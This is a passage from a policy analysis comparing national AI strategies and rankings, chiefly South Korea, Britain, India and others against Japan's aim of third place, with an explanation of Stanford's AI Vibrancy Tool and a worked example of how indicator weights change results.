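South Korea is already third by one measure, the number of notable AI models it produces. It had five in 2025, which moved it up from fourth place a year earlier, its science ministry said in April (Digital Today, 2026). But Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) shows that one company, LG AI Research, made four of the five. Without those four, South Korea would have been level with Britain, France and Canada.

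The government is funding more models through two programmes. The older is a competition to build a national foundation model. In August the ministry reduced the field to teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. It eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies despite the company's strong results on international tests (Lee, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026). The ministry expects to choose two finalists in February 2027.

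The newer programme is to start a month later with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of state investment. According to Nam's *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (2026), the government will spend 3.9 trillion won on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and the rest on training data, and participating companies must match the public money. The programme aims to compete with the leading Chinese open-source models. This goal is more modest than matching the best American models, but easier to check than anything in the contract for Noetra, the company building Japan's state-funded model. Lee's *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) reports doubts about how the government will divide the work between its two programmes. Officials say the older one will concentrate on industry-specific models.

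South Korea's strongest asset is memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors fast enough to keep them busy. The American and Chinese AI industries would struggle to replace this memory, as they would Japan's photoresist.

South Korea is also competing in Japan's chosen field. It has the world's highest density of industrial robots, at 1,220 for every 10,000 factory workers, and a target of 20 trillion won (about $15 billion) of investment in AI for manufacturing, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals* (2026). Nam's *Korea's blueprint* (2026) describes a discussion in which one participant proposed turning experienced shipbuilders' knowledge of welding into training data for humanoid robots. Economy Minister Akazawa and the backers of Noetra hope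 to use Japanese factory skills in much the same way.

South Korea's main weakness is its lack of a frontier model and its dependence on a handful of large companies to produce one. Its lead in patents is also less impressive than it looks. It received 14.31 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024, more than three times Japan's figure, but 42% of its AI patents were still uncited after ten years, compared with 32% of Japan's.

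### Britain, France, Canada, India and the Emirates

The other governments describe their ambitions more loosely. The British government said in its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 that it wanted the country to be an "AI maker" rather than an "AI taker". Britain's strongest asset is research. British authors contributed to nine of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, and London is home to Google DeepMind. The British state spent $1.6 billion on AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, more than any other European government, including $454 million in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026).

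Britain's weakness is that its most important laboratory belongs to an American company, Google. If the US government restricted Google's best models as it restricted Anthropic's, British users might lose access even though the laboratory is in London. Britain also has few industrial robots and received only 0.60 AI patents per 100,000 people in 2024.

The French presidency called its February 2025 strategy "Make France an AI Powerhouse". France has a leading European developer of language models, Mistral, and plenty of nuclear electricity for data centres. Its funding falls short of that ambition, at least in public contracts, which came to $320 million over 12 years, a fifth of the British total.

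The Canadian government used the phrase "Securing Canada's AI Advantage" in a funding package in April 2024. The advantage came from university research, including the work of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the neural networks behind today's models. Canada has had more trouble turning research into large companies.

India approved its national AI programme in March 2024 under the slogan "Making AI in India and Making AI Work for India". It has very many software developers, and its researchers publish slightly more AI papers than American researchers do. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* reports that Amazon plans to invest $35 billion in India by 2030, partly in logistics, and that Microsoft has committed $17.5 billion.

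India's main difficulty is keeping its best people. *AI टैलेंट की जंग* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Jagran, describes leading Indian AI specialists moving abroad and Indian research falling behind as a result. India received about 530 AI patents in 2024, a tenth of Japan's total, though it has more than ten times Japan's population.

The United Arab Emirates wants to be one of the leading nations in AI by 2031. It has energy, capital and a state willing to commit both quickly, and Stanford HAI points to its spending on research centres such as the Technology Innovation Institute. But it has only about 11 million people, so it must attract most of its specialists from abroad. It also needs American export licences for the best chips, and would be at least as exposed as Japan if the supply were cut off.

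Singapore and Germany are also contenders, according to recent data. Singapore does well in rankings that adjust for population, and came third in one that doesn't rely only on that adjustment. Germany has the second-most data centres and a large industrial economy like Japan's. It is probably a closer rival to Japan in factory AI than Britain or Canada is.

### How Stanford's ranking works

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Stanford's AI Index team uses to compare 36 countries. The tool has 42 indicators in eight groups, including research, infrastructure, education and public opinion.

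They first put every indicator on the same scale, giving 100 to the country with the highest value and 0 to the one with the lowest. A country halfway between those two values gets 50. They then take a weighted average of the indicators in each group, and a weighted average of the groups. If a country has no figure for an indicator, they give it the median of the other countries, which can raise a weak country's score or lower a strong one's.

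The weights are a matter of opinion. Four senior members of the team each proposed a set, and the tool uses the median. They gave less weight to education and responsible AI, although they thought both important, because the data covered too few countries. Users can set any weight from 0 to 10 to produce their own ranking.

The choice of indicators matters as much as the weights. In the 2024 version, a country could raise its score by offering more AI degree programmes in English, which favours Britain over Japan. Passing laws that mention AI also raised the score, so Japan's law of May 2025, which has no penalties, would count as much as a strict one. The indicators did not include industrial robots or photoresist. If the Japanese government's plan for physical AI succeeded, much of the success would not appear in this score.

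The latest edition came out in November 2025 and uses data up to 2024 (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025*). India was third with 21.59 points, followed by South Korea with 17.24 and Britain with 16.64. According to Ullah, Japan was ninth with 16.04, just behind the United Arab Emirates and ahead of Canada.

Japan was only 1.2 points behind fourth place but more than 5.5 behind third. Fattorini and colleagues warned in 2024 that small changes in the weights could reorder countries with scores this close. They advised readers to treat ranks below the top few as somewhat flexible.

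Britain's ranking for 2023 illustrates the problem. The 2024 edition placed Britain third and India fourth for that year, but when Outlook Business reported the next edition, it gave their 2023 places as sixth and seventh. Stanford had revised its indicators between the two editions, which probably explains the change.

Stanford also offers a version adjusted for population, which ranked Luxembourg first, Singapore second and the United States third on 2023 data. This version helps measure how fully a country has taken up AI for its size, but it is a poor guide to power, because Luxembourg can't build as much AI as the United States. Japan's security documents are about power, so the unadjusted totals are closer to what the government seems to mean.

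### Japan's place in other rankings

Other organisations use different indicators and get quite different results:

| Ranking | Emphasis | Third place | Japan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford, 2025 edition | AI activity of many kinds | India | 9th of 36 |
| Stanford innovation sub-index, 2023 data | Research and infrastructure | India | 4th of 36 |
| Tortoise Media, fifth edition | Implementation, innovation and investment | Singapore | Joint 11th of 83 |
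| Fierce Network, 2026 | Use of AI in the physical economy | Sweden | 7th |
| CAIDP, 2025 | AI policy and democratic values | A leading group of five | In the group |

Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranks countries on 122 indicators, including some that are not specific to AI, such as total public spending on research. According to loveMONEY, the fifth edition of Tortoise's ranking put Britain fourth, France fifth and South Korea joint sixth. Japan shared 11th place with Saudi Arabia, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The United Arab Emirates was joint 19th, although Stanford ranked it fifth at about the same time.

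Fierce Network's *The FNTV 2026 Global AI Economy Index* (2026) is an opinion piece by a trade publication, so its scores deserve less trust. But it scores countries on how well they put AI to work in factories, ports, hospitals and machines, which is close to Japan's own question. Japan came seventh, its best overall place in the table apart from the democratic values list. South Korea was second, and the United States was tenth.

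*Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), from the American policy organisation CAIDP, assesses the policies and practices of 80 countries and places Japan in the leading group with Canada, South Korea, the Netherlands and Britain. Because it assesses policies and practices, a high place is weak evidence of what a country can build.

The business school IMD publishes a broader ranking that covers digital technology as a whole. South Korea was tenth of 70 economies in IMD's *World Digital and AI Ranking 2026*, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea ranks 10th place in global AI, digital competitiveness* (2026). Japan was 31st of 67 in the 2024 edition, before IMD added AI to the ranking's name.

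WITSA (2026), a federation of technology industry groups, scored 105 economies on seven kinds of AI capability. Entrepreneurship, meaning new AI companies and their investors, had the lowest average score, at 30.6 compared with 62.8 for data. This suggests that many countries outside the leading ones share Japan's shortage of private AI investment. Japan could gain on its rivals by solving this problem first.

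### Ranking Japan, South Korea and Britain on four indicators

A small ranking based on four indicators shows how much the result depends on their weights. Each country gets three points for coming first on an indicator, two for second and one for third. The robot figures are from the International Federation of Robotics and the others from Stanford HAI.

| Indicator | Japan | South Korea | Britain |
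| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | None on the chart: 1 point | 5: 3 points | 1: 2 points |
| AI patents per 100,000 people, 2024 | 4.30: 2 points | 14.31: 3 points | 0.60: 1 point |
| Data centres, 2025 | 222: 2 points | Fewer than 144: 1 point | 523: 3 points |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 44,500: 3 points | About 30,600: 2 points | About 2,500: 1 point |

With equal weights, South Korea wins by one point. Now count one indicator three times, so that it makes up half of the total weight:

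| Weighting | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four equal | South Korea, 9 | Japan, 8 | Britain, 7 |
| Robots count three times | Japan, 14 | South Korea, 13 | Britain, 9 |
| Notable models count three times | South Korea, 15 | Britain, 11 | Japan, 10 |

Japan ranks first, second or last among the three countries depending on the measure. A minister who wanted good news would cite robots, where Japan does best, and an opposition politician would cite models, where it does worst.

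The last row would change if just one of the notable models missing from Stanford's chart were Japanese. Japan would then tie with Britain on that indicator and rank second overall.

Scoring countries by rank also hides the size of the gaps between them. On Stanford's scale from 0 to 100, South Korea would stay ahead of Japan even if robots counted for half the total, because it is close behind Japan in robots and far ahead in models and patents. Japan would pass South Korea only if robots counted for about 60%.

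Population also affects the robot comparison. Japan installs more robots than South Korea, but South Korea has more per factory worker. If the ranking used robots per worker, South Korea would come first under all three sets of weights. The Japanese government's robot targets are totals, which favor larger countries.

### The argument against aiming for third place

One objection is that third place is too far behind second to mean much. In Stanford's latest edition, India was about 15 points behind China but only 6 ahead of Canada in tenth place. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China got a similar result with another method. It compared 46 countries on 41 indicators and, as 刘 (2026) reported in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, put the third country 20.5 points behind China, a wider gap than the one between China and the United States.

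On this view, the third-ranked country is just the first in a large group. It would have much the same problems as the tenth, including reliance on foreign chips and frontier models and the risk of being cut off from them.

In a September 2026 interview, published as 김's *스탠퍼드 AI인덱스 총괄 "한국, AI 3강 가려면 특화모델 더 내놔야"* (2026), the head of Stanford's AI Index said that to reach the top three, South Korea should develop specialised models for its industries instead of competing with the United States and China on giant general ones. The head added that the country should also treat sovereign AI as a matter of infrastructure, data and skilled people as well as models.

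Kim (2026), in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, goes further, arguing that the race is now about turning AI into national power rather than inventing better models. South Korea could do this by connecting American inventions with its own factories and chips. Participants in the discussion Nam reported also wanted South Korea to become indispensable to both leading powers. Japan has the same idea, but if both countries can supply good factory robots, neither will be indispensable to the United States or China.

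#### Pooling money and chips

Middle-sized countries could also combine their efforts. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI so that it would not have to choose between the great powers and the largest technology companies. Working together would address these countries' main weakness, which is that each pays separately for something that gets better with size.

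Japan and South Korea, for example, could share a base model. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, and the South Korean programme about 10,000. Both projects have to train their models in general abilities such as language and reasoning before anyone can adapt them to a factory. Together, the two countries could do this training on about 37,500 chips and pay for it once. Each could then add its own industrial data and keep the finished weights as protection against a cutoff.

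The combined budget would still be small, however. The Japanese state may pay Noetra up to 1 trillion yen and the South Korean state plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, together just under $10 billion over several years. Alphabet spent about nine times as much on capital investment in 2025 alone. Britain, France, Canada and Germany would have to join before the sums began to look comparable, and each new member would want a say in where the data centre went and which companies got the contracts.

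Japan and South Korea would be awkward partners, especially in physical AI. Their companies compete in cars, ships and electronics, so a Japanese carmaker would not want its assembly data to improve a model used by Hyundai. The two countries could more easily share the general stage of training, which relies mostly on public text and images. Japan's July plan for a network of open models with friendly countries could be a start, although it has no published budget.

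Countries that pool their efforts can still be ranked separately. In Epoch AI's count of notable models, a model that Japanese and South Korean researchers built together would add one to each country's total. Joint models would not help Japan catch up with South Korea, but they could move it ahead of countries that did not take part.

#### The case for a stated rank

Supporters of a ranking goal can reply that governments do not spend money on vague aims. A minister who asks for a trillion yen to "promote AI" competes with every other ministry that has a worthy cause. If the Cabinet has declared third place the goal, the same minister can show that South Korea has ordered 10,000 chips and ask what Japan will do about it. The public can also understand a ranking, as can the engineers and investors the government wants to attract.

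South Korea provides some evidence for this. It has a top-three goal, two state programmes for models and a ministry that reports the country's rank each time Stanford publishes new figures. But South Korea had LG, Samsung and SK Hynix before it set the goal, and a government without a target could have bought the same chips. The goal probably helped officials win money for AI, but it is less clear that it helped them spend the money better.

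Aiming for a rank can also lead a government to misdirect spending. If Japan adopted Stanford's score as its target, the cheapest way to gain 1.2 points might be to open English-language degree programmes and pass another AI law. If it adopted the count of notable models, officials would have a reason to fund large general models that make headlines instead of a less prominent but useful model for fitting car doors. The Japanese government's draft names no measure, which avoids this risk for now but also leaves ministries without guidance on where to spend.
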